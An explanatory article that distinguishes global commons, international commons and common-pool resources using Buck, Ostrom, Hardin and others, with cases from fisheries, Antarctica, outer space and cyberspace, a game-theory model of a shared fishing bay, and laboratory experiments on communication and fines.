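# Global commons, international commons and common-pool resources: how they differ, and what exclusion means for governing AI and compute

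## What are a commons and a common-pool resource?

In its oldest sense, a commons is land that many people use together, such as a village pasture. The word now also covers the high seas, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space. A common-pool resource is something that many people use, that shrinks as they use it, and that is expensive to guard, such as a stock of fish or a groundwater basin. Writers often treat the two terms as synonyms. They also often use "global commons" and "international commons" interchangeably, although every state may lawfully enter a global commons, while the states that share an international commons may keep others out. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) also use this vocabulary to describe advanced AI systems, or the computing power behind them, as a resource for many states to share.

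Much of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "exclusion". It can mean keeping people out in practice, which takes fences, patrols or passwords and costs money. It can also mean the legal power to keep people out. Someone can have either without the other. A landowner may have the right to turn trespassers off a mountain but no way of doing so, and a gang may keep people out of a harbour that belongs to the state.

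### Resources, domains and property

Buck (1998), in *The Global Commons*, defines a resource as anything that serves the needs of an organism, and a resource domain as the fixed space in which a resource lies. Fish are a resource, and the ocean is their domain. Sometimes the domain is itself the resource, as the ocean is for a cargo ship that needs only a route. A resource can also be a position rather than a substance. For example, a telecommunications company may want a position for its satellite in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite matches the earth's rotation.

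In this literature, "property" means a bundle of rights over a thing rather than the thing itself, and different people can hold different rights in the bundle. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) distinguish five such rights. Access is the right to enter a defined physical property. Withdrawal is the right to take its products, such as fish. Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it. Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access and how they may transfer that access. Alienation, or transfer, is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

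In fisheries people tend to hold these rights cumulatively, so Schlager and Ostrom can place them on a scale:

| Position | Rights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Access and withdrawal | Permit holders in Alaska's salmon and herring fisheries |
| Claimant | The same, plus management | Net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal |
| Proprietor | The same, plus exclusion | Cod-trap fishers of Newfoundland |
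| Owner | The same, plus alienation | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

The Jambudwip crews have agreed among themselves on rules for placing their nets. At the start of each season, every crew picks a spot for its large bag net. No crew may set its net directly in front of or behind another's, and each crew keeps its spot until the season ends, even if it moves elsewhere. But the crews do not control who comes to fish. In Newfoundland the local community does, because only local fishers may enter the lottery that assigns cod-trap places.

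States also hold bundles of rights. Buck notes that members of the Antarctic Treaty System, the set of agreements that governs the continent, may build research stations there but may not transfer their access to a non-member. By contrast, a state with a slot in geostationary orbit may lease it to another country.

A right can also exist in practice without existing in law. The main case in Schlager and Ostrom is the Maine lobster fishery, where the state owns the grounds and anyone who obtains a licence may fish. Before 1920 the men of each harbour nonetheless kept the nearby grounds for themselves by cutting the ropes on intruders' traps. This made them proprietors in practice, though legally they were only authorised users. Motors then let men from the inner bays reach open water, which made it harder to keep them out. In the south of the state, the open-water crews concluded that constant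 trap-cutting would hurt them more than sharing, and their boundaries slowly gave way. The lobstermen of Monhegan Island instead persuaded the legislature to forbid fishing in "Monhegan waters" from late June to the end of the year, so the state began to enforce a territory that had until then rested on custom.

### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. Subtractability, or rivalry, is the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others. Excludability is how easy and cheap it is in practice to keep someone from using the good. Buck illustrates both with her car and with national defence. She can easily stop others from driving her car, and only one person can drive it at a time. A strong defence protects everyone in the country whether they want it or not, and one more resident does not reduce the protection others receive.

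The car is a private good and the army is a public good, the two types that the economist Paul Samuelson recognised in 1954. In 1965 James Buchanan added the club good, which members share and outsiders are excluded from. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent added the fourth type, the common-pool resource, in 1977.

| | Easy to keep people out | Costly to keep people out |
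|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a car | Common-pool resource: a stock of ocean fish |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a play in a half-empty theatre | Public good: national defence |

A theatre can turn away anyone without a ticket, and one more spectator takes nothing from the rest. By contrast, the ocean is too wide to patrol cheaply, and any fish one crew catches is no longer available to the others.

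The Ostroms treated excludability and subtractability as matters of degree. On a sold-out night, for example, a theatre seat is as subtractable as a car. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) adds that both properties depend on the technology and institutions of the time. If someone finds a way to exclude people who do not pay, a good that looked public may no longer be public.

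Buck's example is the lighthouse, which textbooks long used as the model of a public good. Nobody can hide the beam from one ship in sight while showing it to another. But ships eventually have to come into port, and most do so on a predictable schedule. When Scotland needed better lighthouses in the late eighteenth century, Parliament set up the Northern Lighthouse Board, which charged a duty on all ships and decked vessels that sailed the North Sea area. In Buck's view, this effectively turned the Scottish lights into toll goods, her term for club goods.

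The board never withheld the light itself, so a skipper who had dodged the duty could still steer by it. The charge was workable because ships needed a harbour, which is much easier to watch than the open sea. Charging moved the lighthouse towards the club-good cell without changing the beam, though not as far as a theatre with a locked door. Buck warns against treating the four cells as a fixed taxonomy.

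### Two definitions of a common-pool resource

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom defines common-pool resources by their physical and economic characteristics. One person's use leaves less for others, and most such resources are large enough for many people to use at once, which makes it costly to keep anyone out. Her examples include forests, irrigation systems and man-made resources such as mainframe computers. The definition doesn't depend on law, so a forest of this kind is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a village, a company, a government or nobody.

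Buck's definition of a common-pool resource adds two legal elements. The resource must be subtractable and fall under a property regime, which is a set of laws, treaties or customs that fixes who holds which rights. The regime must also have "a legally defined user pool" whose members nobody can efficiently keep out of the domain. One of her examples is a forest that the people of a Swiss alpine village own together, where every villager may cut a limited amount of timber. Buck counts this as low excludability because the villagers have a right to the wood, regardless of how hard it would be to guard the trees.

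The two definitions usually cover the same things, but they differ in some cases. For Ostrom, a stock of fish in a sea where no law or custom governs who may fish is plainly a common-pool resource. On Buck's wording it is not yet one, because it has neither a property regime nor a defined pool of users. Now suppose that one padlock would secure a granary, but a law gives every villager a share of the grain. For Ostrom, the grain is a private good with a generous rule attached. If Buck's treatment of the Swiss forest is a guide, she could call the grain a common-pool resource, because the villagers' legal right is an obstacle to excluding them.

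On Buck's definition, therefore, a legislature or a treaty can make something a common-pool resource by granting people access to it. On Ostrom's, granting access changes who may use the resource, but not whether it is a common-pool resource, unless how hard it is to guard also changes. Someone who argues that a thing needs shared rules because it is a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense is giving a reason, namely that the thing runs down with use and is hard to guard. If they use the term in Buck's sense, they are partly reporting that shared rules already exist.

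Ostrom's definition is also better for comparing institutions, because it keeps the resource constant while the rules vary. This lets Schlager and Ostrom compare defended and undefended lobster grounds on the same coast. Buck's definition is useful in international law, where states often argue about who belongs to the user pool.

### Open access and common property

A third term, "common property", has caused more confusion than either of these. Schlager and Ostrom found that political economists applied "common-property resource" to things a government owned, things no one owned, and things a community owned and defended. Some used it for any common-pool resource with more than one user, whatever the property rights.

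Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, disputed a maxim popular among economists, that everybody's property is nobody's property. They argued that common property belongs to a definite group of owners with equal rights of use, and that people outside the group have no share in it unless they come to terms with the owners. In their view, "property" has no meaning without this exclusion. Economists had for years called the fisheries of the high seas common property, which Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop thought was a contradiction in terms because no one owned the fish. Roman lawyers called unowned things *res nullius*. The modern term for a situation in which no one has the right to exclude anyone is open access.

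The grazing commons of Europe were common property in the strict sense, with many rules. Everyone's animals went out and came off on the same days, and they grazed only in daylight. Each owner needed enough feed of his own to carry his stock through the nights and the closed season, which limited the size of his herd. Where that was not enough, the users set quotas for one another, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese, a practice the English called "stinting". The commons of Great Britain shrank over the centuries, which Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop attribute to lords who wanted the land for sheep once commercial wool paid well, and to changes in farming that broke up the open fields. They deny that overgrazing was a cause.

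The best-known argument about the commons comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). Hardin was a biologist concerned mainly with human population growth, and he illustrated his argument with herdsmen who graze cattle on a shared pasture. For centuries, war, poaching and disease may keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once life becomes secure, each herdsman considers adding another animal. He will receive the full price when he sells it but bear only a small part of the damage from the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore adds the animal. The others reason in the same way, and they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined, although none of them wanted that. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and government regulation, and thought only regulation would work for population.

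The pasture in this story is, in Hardin's words, "open to all". It has no members and no limit on how many animals each person may graze. That makes it an open-access pasture, unlike an English common where a villager might have a quota of two cows. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) make this point in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, and also argue that Hardin confused a resource (the pasture) with a way of governing it (letting everyone in). They would use the word "commons" only for a form of governance in which a community shares a resource on its own terms and can keep non-members out. Buck uses the word for the domain, the place where common-pool resources lie. The phrase "global commons" therefore makes sense in Buck's usage, as the name of a very large place that every state may enter, but it is close to a contradiction in the usage of Frischmann and colleagues, because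 a place open to everyone has no outsiders to keep out.

Thirty years after his essay, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that he had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails, and that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". This correction fixes only part of his argument, because management and exclusion are separate rights. The Jambudwip crews have the right to manage but not the right to exclude, while villagers might bar every stranger from their pasture and still put no limit on their own herds. Hardin's herdsmen had neither right, so none of them could turn away a newcomer or limit the animals of the men already there.

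## How does a global commons differ from an international commons?

Buck considers very large resource domains that are outside any one country's jurisdiction. She divides them by who may lawfully enter. A global commons is a domain to which all nations have legal access, such as outer space. An international commons is one that several nations share, such as the Mediterranean Sea. She writes that the distinction matters because international commons "are exclusionary while global commons are not".

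"Global commons" and "international commons" both refer to places rather than to the resources in them, so a global commons is not just a very large common-pool resource. Size also doesn't determine whether a commons is international or global. Buck counts an apartment building's parking lot as a commons, but it is neither international nor global because it lies inside one country.

### The Mediterranean and Antarctica

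Buck considers the Mediterranean exclusionary because only Mediterranean governments take part in the Mediterranean Action Plan, through which the coastal states deal with pollution. That shows who makes the rules, but a Japanese freighter can still cross the Mediterranean without asking the coastal states for permission. The Mediterranean is therefore an international commons for rule-making, but much closer to a global one for navigation.

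Buck's distinction works better when we apply it to one right at a time, the way Schlager and Ostrom analyze fishing communities. In their terms, Japan has access to the Mediterranean but no part in managing it under the Action Plan. Someone who says that a domain "excludes" outsiders should therefore specify whether it bars them from entering, from taking anything, or from voting.

Antarctica is hard to classify. Buck calls it "technically" an international commons because its regime admits only a small number of nations, but she treats it as one of her four global commons, alongside the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. She notes that most international commons are regional, whereas the states that run Antarctica are not a group of neighbours, and that no group of nations has recognised territorial claims there. She adds that United Nations environmental treaties had given the Antarctic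 regime some characteristics of a global commons.

The first two of these points are not relevant to Buck's own test. They suggest that the member states have a weak basis for excluding others from the regime, but not that they admit everyone. By her definition, Antarctica remains an international commons, at least for decision-making. Most lists of global commons still include it, which can give the false impression that every state has an equal say in how it is run.

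### Exclusion in law and exclusion in practice

Buck's distinction concerns the right to exclude. "Common-pool resource", in Ostrom's sense, concerns excludability, or how hard it is to keep people out in practice. Since the answer to one question does not settle the other, there are four combinations. Every resource in this table is subtractable:

| | Easy to keep others out in practice | Costly to keep others out in practice |
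|---|---|---|
| **All states have legal access to the domain (global commons)** | A small patch of sunlit ground on the Moon | Slots in geostationary orbit; fish of the high seas |
| **Some states may exclude the rest (international commons)** | Water behind a dam that two states own jointly | Fish in a gulf whose waters belong to a few coastal states |

Under Ostrom's definition, only the resources in the right-hand column are common-pool resources, because someone can easily keep others from using those in the left-hand column.

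Buck herself discusses the orbital slots. It is difficult to keep nations or businesses out of space, and only one satellite at a time can occupy a given location in the geostationary ring, so the slots are common-pool resources within a global commons. The fish in the gulf are equally hard to guard, but the coastal states have the legal right to ban foreign boats, although they will need patrols to enforce the ban. The dam's two owners have the right to exclude others and can do so easily because they control the gates.

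The patch of lunar ground is the reverse of the gulf, because the first to arrive can exclude others without having any right to do so, like the gang that controls a public harbour. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) points out that some locations on celestial bodies are more desirable than others because they offer sunlight or water. Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the founding agreement of space law, requires "free access to all areas of celestial bodies", but a lander that stands on the best spot keeps everyone else off it.

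The law can also treat a domain differently from the things in it. All states may enter space, yet a state with an assigned orbital slot may lease it to another country. Anyone may sail the high seas, but the fish in a trawler's hold belong to its owner. A domain's status as a global commons therefore doesn't determine who owns what people take from it or which positions they may occupy.

Legal access also doesn't guarantee that a state can reach a global commons. A country without a space programme has the same right to enter orbit as the United States, and nobody is trying to stop it, but it lacks the rockets to get there. Buck thinks the global commons escaped appropriation for so long only because they were hard to reach and their resources were not worth the effort. *Managing the global commons* (2016) traces their legal openness to *mare liberum*, the "free sea" of the Dutch jurist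 Hugo Grotius. Grotius wanted to preserve freedom of access for the benefit of all, but in practice the principle came to mean "first come, first served", which favoured industrialised countries.

### Things open to everyone and things owned by no one

Lawyers often describe these domains with two terms from Roman law. *Res communes* are things such as light and air, which anyone may use but no individual or government can acquire as a whole. *Res nullius* are things that no one currently owns but someone can acquire by taking possession. Buck gives stray cats and whales as examples.

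The practical difference between *res nullius* and *res communes* is whether taking a thing makes it yours. A state can acquire an uninhabited island by occupying it if the island is *res nullius*, but not if it is *res communes*. Whaling on the high seas involves both categories, because the sea stays open to everyone while the whale becomes private property once someone catches it.

Buck finds the Roman categories of limited use for common-pool resources, partly because they leave out the flow of resources from a domain. Modern writers also disagree about what the terms mean. *The planetary commons* (Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 2024) explains *res communes* as "owned by everyone", which is a stronger claim than Buck's "accessible to any user". A country that has never launched anything could demand a share of what others extract from the Moon if everyone owned the Moon, but not if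 everyone were merely allowed to use it.

### Other definitions

The UN System Task Team's *Global governance and governance of the global commons in the global partnership* (2013), written by five United Nations bodies, gives a definition with the same two parts as Buck's: a location beyond any one state's jurisdiction and access for every nation. It names the same four domains (the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space), but without Buck's reservation about Antarctica's limited membership.

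A domain can be a global commons without being the common heritage of mankind, a principle under which states may not appropriate an area and should share its benefits. The five bodies also write that this principle guides all four domains, but it applies less widely than that. ASIL's *Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2018) notes that in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the principle covers "the Area", which is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources. It does not cover the waters above. For the Moon, the principle appears in an agreement that few states have joined.

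The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) gave an earlier definition in its *World Conservation Strategy* of 1980. It defined the global commons as the parts of the earth's surface that are beyond national jurisdictions, such as the open ocean, or held in common, such as the atmosphere. It said Antarctica was the only landmass that might qualify. This definition covers only the earth, so it leaves out space.

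The political scientist Oran Young uses "international commons" differently from Buck, to mean resources beyond the jurisdiction of any state. He calls resources that extend across borders, such as a river or an oil field, "shared natural resources". *Stuck In the Mud?*, an essay on globalisation and the environment, cites his 1994 work for a similar distinction between commons, which may be global or regional, and transboundary resources. The high seas are therefore an international commons for Young and a global commons for Buck. His shared natural resources come closest to her international commons, since the states that share them can usually keep everyone else out.

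These definitions all concern law or location, neither of which shows whether a resource is hard to guard. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, has separate entries for resources that are hard to guard and resources that lie outside national jurisdictions. The first entry, *global commons pool resources*, covers global resources that run down with use and are especially costly to keep people from using, such as the oceans and migratory species, and it specifies that the term does not refer to property rights. The second, *global commons*, requires that a resource be outside national jurisdictions. The wildebeest that migrate between Tanzania and Kenya could fall under the first entry but not the second, because they stay within the two countries.

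Because the definition is legal, a place can also stop being a global commons without any physical change. Vogler (2012), in *Global Commons Revisited*, calls the global commons "socially constructed" and argues that states have responded to problems in the commons mainly by extending sovereignty over them. When a coastal state gains the right to control fishing in waters that were open to all, foreign crews lose their legal access to the fish, but the fish remain a common-pool resource because they are no easier to catch or guard than before.

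### Planetary commons

Some scientists and lawyers want to drop the test of jurisdiction. Rockström and colleagues define "planetary commons" by how they help keep the earth stable, regardless of where they are. The category includes the existing global commons on earth, as well as the Amazon rainforest, northern permafrost, coral reefs and wetlands.

Rockström and colleagues' main example is the Amazon. When people clear or degrade the forest, it releases carbon and absorbs less, and the whole world bears the consequences. But the forest lies within sovereign states, so the rules for global commons do not apply to it. They also argue that most of those rules aim at fair use of resources rather than keeping natural systems working, because states negotiated them on the assumption that the earth would remain stable.

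Access plays almost no part in this proposal. If Brazil barred every foreigner from its share of the Amazon, the forest would still be a planetary commons. Foreigners would have an assurance that the host countries will look after the forest, and a binding scheme would compensate those countries for doing so. In economists' terms, the forest supplies a public good, because no country can keep another from benefiting from a stable climate, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. The timber is not a public good, because a tree that one logger fells is gone for the next, and the tree's owners may legally refuse to sell it.

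"Commons" in this phrase therefore means that everyone has an interest in how a place is managed, even if they have no right to go there. Rockström and colleagues accept that this would challenge state sovereignty and might raise fears of "climate and environmental colonialism". They expect states to join voluntarily, with oversight perhaps starting at the UN General Assembly, and suggest that smaller clubs of committed states could move first. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Planetary Commons Approach for Environmental Governance*, a summary produced with a research centre of the United Nations University, promotes the idea.

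The voluntary element limits what the new term can achieve. Outer space is a global commons under Buck's definition because states already have a right to it, whereas calling the Amazon a planetary commons gives outsiders no rights there until Brazil and its neighbours agree to them, so at present the label is an argument for a treaty.

### Is outer space a global commons?

Outer space is Buck's standard example of a global commons, but a US executive order of April 2020 on the recovery and use of space resources states that the United States does not view it as one. Martinez and Johnson of the Secure World Foundation also conclude, from the text of the treaties, that space is not a global commons.

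Martinez and Johnson base their legal argument on two articles of the Outer Space Treaty. Article I makes all states free to explore and use space. Article II prohibits national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. They find nothing else in the treaty that gives space a special status. The treaty does use the phrase "province of all mankind", but applies it to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself. On their reading, each state is free to act in space, but humanity does not collectively own it.

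Martinez and Johnson also look at how states use the term "global commons". None of the five UN space treaties mentions a "global common", and neither do the main guidelines of the UN committee that drafted them. A UN commission on environment and development called space a global commons in 1987, but the Pact for the Future, from a 2024 UN summit, does not. The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources to be the common heritage of mankind. Only 18 states ratified it, Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Martinez and Johnson also cite a 2023 study of space cooperation agreements by Pic and colleagues, who found that richer countries referred less often to principles associated with the commons.

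The issue is more pressing now that companies hope to mine the Moon. If lunar ice belongs to everyone, every state has a legal and perhaps a financial interest in what a company extracts. The company has a much stronger case for keeping the ice if states merely have a freedom to use space, as a fishing crew keeps its catch.

This argument is strong against collective ownership, but Buck's definition requires legal access for all nations, not collective ownership, and Martinez and Johnson find that access in Article I. Space also fits the definition at the start of their own paper, which describes global commons as areas outside national jurisdictions that actors from all nations can reach or use. They also object that a global commons ought to be somewhere on the globe, but they admit that this objection is perhaps glib.

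The term's absence from the treaties proves less than they suggest. They write that "global commons" is not a legal term, yet they give the high seas, the atmosphere and Antarctica as examples. The UN committee on space also works by consensus, so a few determined members can keep a word out of its documents even if most others would accept it. The term's absence from those documents shows that states disagree. The finding by Pic and colleagues supports this, since it suggests that poorer countries still use the language that richer ones avoid. The American order records one government's view and does not change Article I, which still binds the United States.

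Martinez and Johnson also confuse law with practice when they discuss economics. They classify both orbits and the lunar surface as non-excludable because Article I guarantees free access. But excludability depends on how hard it is to keep others out, not on whether they have a legal right to enter. Their classification is still right for orbits, because it is hard to stop others from launching, but it is probably wrong for a small, valuable site on the Moon.

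They make a stronger case when they warn against treating space as a single thing. Geostationary slots, lunar craters and the space between planets differ in scarcity and in how easily someone could occupy them. Calling space a commons also does not create a duty to share profits. A government that wants a share of the proceeds from lunar ice needs a treaty like the Moon Agreement, but with more members.

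### Cyberspace as a global commons

Some writers now call AI a global commons. The closest precedent for applying the term to a technology is cyberspace because, unlike the high seas and orbits, it would not exist if no one used it. A 2011 NATO report, *Assured Access to the Global Commons*, listed cyberspace alongside the high seas, international airspace and outer space. In the report, cyberspace included the radio spectrum that carries data as well as cables, towers, servers, computers and the internet.

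In 2013 the political scientist Mark Raymond replied in *Puncturing the Myth of the Internet as a Commons* that the internet fails both of the economists' tests for a common-pool resource. He found it only slightly subtractable. Heavy traffic can slow parts of the network, but operators can add capacity, route data more efficiently or charge by usage. Globally, the internet becomes more valuable as more people join it. Even the NATO report states that cyberspace cannot be "used up".

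It is also easy to keep people off the internet. Raymond's examples include China's filtering of foreign websites, the shutdowns that the governments of Egypt and Myanmar ordered, and attacks in which hackers flood a site with requests until it can no longer serve anyone else. He concedes that some exclusion is possible at sea, in the air and in space, but he considers it much easier online. Cyberspace also depends entirely on manufactured equipment, most of which is privately owned.

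Raymond therefore likens the internet to a club good and describes it as a set of "nested clubs". Every user belongs to the club of people with a connection, the smaller club of their provider's customers, and the club of people who connect from their country. Many also belong to others, such as the subscribers to a newspaper. Each club has its own rules about who may join and what members may do.

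Raymond's evidence includes both exclusion by right, as when a government blocks a website under a legal power it claims to have, and exclusion by force, as when a hacker overwhelms one. Both count equally against the claim that the internet is a common-pool resource, because that claim is only about whether people can be excluded in practice. But he goes too far when he treats any charge for access as proof that something is not a commons. A government can charge for fishing licences even where it is hard to stop people from fishing without one.

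His reply also leaves open whether cyberspace could be a global commons in Buck's sense, which depends on legal access rather than cost. Ownership of the equipment is the more serious obstacle here. A ship on the high seas crosses no one's property, whereas a message to a server in Frankfurt travels over company-owned cables and ends at a machine on German territory. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives all states the right to use outer space, but no equivalent gives them the right to use that server, which its owner can switch off and Germany can regulate.

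Raymond thinks NATO called cyberspace a commons for a political purpose. NATO's underlying concern in the report was that hackers and malicious software threaten access to cyberspace, which modern economies and armed forces depend on. Raymond calls the term "a rhetorical wedge" for securing cyberspace. Campaigners for free access to information online used the same language for different reasons, and Raymond notes that one can share their aims without accepting that the internet is a commons.

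He also thinks the label draws attention to the wrong problem. Fishery rules have to prevent overuse. On the internet, overuse is hardly a danger, but one club's rules can easily disrupt another club. In 2008 Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally interrupted access to the site around the world. Raymond therefore proposes that no club should regulate its internal affairs in ways that cut off or disrupt other users, and that those responsible should repair any such damage as quickly as they can.

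## Why does exclusion matter for a shared resource?

Hardin's herdsmen could neither turn away newcomers nor limit one another's animals. A small model can show what each of these missing rights is worth. Its numbers are illustrative, but the economics come from H. Scott Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). Gordon argued that fishermen are often poor even where the fishing grounds are rich because, when anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until the average boat only covers its costs.

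### Overuse

Suppose several crews fish in the same bay for a total of X boat-days in a season. After fuel, gear and wages, each boat-day earns 12 − 0.1X. A boat-day earns almost 12 when there is little fishing, but each additional one lowers the return on all the others by 0.1, because the boats are after the same fish. The crews' combined surplus is X(12 − 0.1X), which peaks at 360 when X = 60 and each boat-day earns 6.

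A company that owned the whole bay would stop at 60 boat-days, but crews that share it have a reason to fish more. A crew already fishing x boat-days earns 12 − 0.1X from one more and loses about 0.1 on each of its own x boat-days. It ignores the same loss on the other crews' boat-days, so it stops when 12 − 0.1X = 0.1x. Adding up this condition over n crews gives n(12 − 0.1X) = 0.1X, so X = 120n/(n + 1). This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no crew can gain by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

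| Independent crews | Total effort | Surplus for all crews | Surplus per crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 109 | 119 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows open access. The crews still catch fish and earn wages, but they could earn as much in other work, so they are no better off than they would be without the bay.

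This model covers only one season. If heavy fishing leaves too few fish to breed, next year's returns also fall, and the loss is larger than the table shows.

### Restraint without exclusion

Now suppose five crews agree to hold their total effort at 60 boat-days, or 12 each. Their joint surplus rises from 200 to 360. But outsiders can enter the bay at a cost of 50, perhaps the price of moving a boat there.

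Before the agreement, no outsider would have paid the 50 to enter. With a sixth independent crew, total effort would have settled at about 103 boat-days and each crew would have earned about 29. After the agreement, the five members keep to their 60 boat-days, but a newcomer isn't bound by it and does best by fishing 30. Total effort becomes 90 and each boat-day earns 3, so the newcomer makes 90, or 40 after the cost of entry. The members now earn 180 in total, less than the 200 they earned before they agreed to limit their fishing. A second outsider would stay away, because two newcomers would earn only 40 each before paying the 50.

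The agreement itself attracted the newcomer, because leaving fish in the water raised the return on a boat-day from 2 to 6 and made the bay worth the cost of entry. If the members tried to deter outsiders by threatening to drop the agreement as soon as anyone arrived, a newcomer would have good reason to doubt the threat. Once the newcomer had paid to enter, going back to unrestrained fishing would reduce the members' total from 180 to about 147.

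The members can take a middle course by restraining themselves less. If they fish 76 boat-days instead of 60, an outsider could earn at most about 48, which is less than the cost of entry. The members then keep the bay to themselves and make about 334. This works less well when entry is cheaper. If entering cost only 20, they would have to fish 92 boat-days to keep outsiders away, and would make about 258. If entry were free, they would have to fish 120 boat-days and would make nothing.

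A high cost of entry therefore excludes people in practice, even where nobody has the right to exclude them. In the model, how far a group can restrain its own use without losing out depends on how hard it is for others to enter.

### Exclusion without restraint

Suppose instead that a free fence keeps all outsiders out of the bay, but the five crews have no agreement on how much to fish. Each crew still chooses its own effort, so the total is 100 boat-days and the surplus is 200. The crews lose 160 of the 360 they could have had, entirely because of their own excess fishing.

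A promise to fish less would not solve this by itself. If four crews keep to 12 boat-days each, the fifth does best by fishing 36. It would earn about 130 instead of 72, while each of the others would drop to about 43. Excluding outsiders does not remove this temptation, so English villages that already kept strangers off their pastures also limited how many cows each villager could graze.

### Experiments on communication and fines

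The model assumes that people keep their promises only when it benefits them. Many political theorists have assumed the same, and concluded that users of a shared resource need an outside authority to enforce their agreements. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in the laboratory. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's statement in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words.

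Their basic game followed Gordon's model. Eight participants sat at computer terminals and in each round divided a set of tokens between two markets. The first market paid a fixed return per token. The second was the common-pool resource, where the return per token fell as the group put in more, and each participant received a share in proportion to the tokens they had invested. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not what any one person had done.

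The group would earn most by putting 36 tokens into the second market, but game theory predicts that it will put in 64, or eight tokens each. The second market stops being better than the first at 72 tokens, and the formula used for the fishing crews then gives 72 × 8/9 = 64. With 64 tokens invested, the group would get only about 40 per cent of the available surplus. In the basic game the participants invested more than 64, so they did worse than the theory predicted.

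Ostrom and colleagues then changed the rules in three ways:

- **Communication alone.** After ten rounds, the participants could talk face to face before returning to their terminals to decide in private. Nothing bound them to what they said, so the theory predicts no change. They used the time to work out the best total and agree on what each person should invest. When the next total came out too high, they scolded the culprits without knowing who they were. Some people broke their word, but joint returns rose a great deal.
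- **Fines alone.** Participants could pay a fee to fine someone else. A purely self-interested player would never do this, because the fee is a certain loss. Many did it anyway, mostly to people who had invested too much, although a few seem to have hit back at more restrained players after receiving fines of their own. The fines improved the use of the resource, but people spent so much on punishing each other that their net returns fell substantially.
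- **Communication and fines.** Participants could talk once and decide whether to adopt a system of fines. The groups that adopted one earned 90 per cent of the maximum, even after subtracting the fines. This was the best result in any of the team's common-pool experiments.

The third result needs some caution because these groups chose to have fines, and a group that can agree on fines may also be better at cooperating in general. Later experiments give clearer support for communication than for fines. Ostrom also took part in a study in which players moved avatars around a screen to collect tokens from a shared supply. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication improved the group's results, while costly fines did not improve the harvest. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which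 fines between players raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also talk, and informal agreements worked significantly better.

Fines from an outside authority have a better record in the laboratory than fines between players, but they depend on enforcement. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran a similar game with villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local resources. Players chose how much time to spend harvesting in a forest. In five villages, they could talk between rounds. In five others, the researchers limited everyone to the ideal amount of time, with a penalty for breaking the rule and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. Villagers under the rule harvested more than those who had only talked. The researchers chose the low chance of inspection because it is realistic for rural areas in developing countries, so the result is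 a warning about weakly enforced rules more than about rules in general.

For exclusion, the most important feature of the 1992 experiments is that there were always eight players. Nobody else could join and profit from their restraint, so a promise among the eight covered everyone who could use the resource. The experiments therefore show that people can often solve the second problem, restraint among members, without an outside enforcer, but they did not test whether people could keep such a promise if anyone were free to join.

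Experiments on group size do not fill this gap, because making a closed group larger does not open it to outsiders. Of seven papers that compared smaller and larger groups, five found no significant difference in how much people took, but the groups nearly always had fewer than ten members.

### Ostrom's design principles

Real users of a shared resource have to set their own boundaries. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources and found 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems described in enough detail to compare. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how, and the other 11 had no organisation. Every group that had organised itself successfully had some rule about who could use the resource, rules for dividing it up, and ways to monitor users and punish those who broke the rules.

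The rules themselves varied enormously. The researchers counted 27 kinds of rule about who could join, such as living in a certain place or belonging to an organisation, and 112 kinds of rule about what users could take. Ostrom hoped to find out which of them led to success, but the answer differed from place to place and she gave up. Instead she looked for more general features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight, which she called design principles:

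| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it begins and ends |
| 2. Fit | The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more |
| 3. Collective choice | Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them |
| 4. Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, check what others take and what state the resource is in |
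| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally |
| 7. Recognition | The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules |
| 8. Nested organisation | If the resource is part of a larger system, there are layers of governance to match |

Ostrom later thought "best practices" might have been a better name than "design principles", because the farmers and fishers had not designed their systems with these principles in mind.

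The first principle corresponds to the fence in the model. The second, fourth and fifth principles cover rules on use, monitoring and penalties for the five crews inside it. A system could follow all four principles and still fail for other reasons, such as a dispute that nobody can settle.

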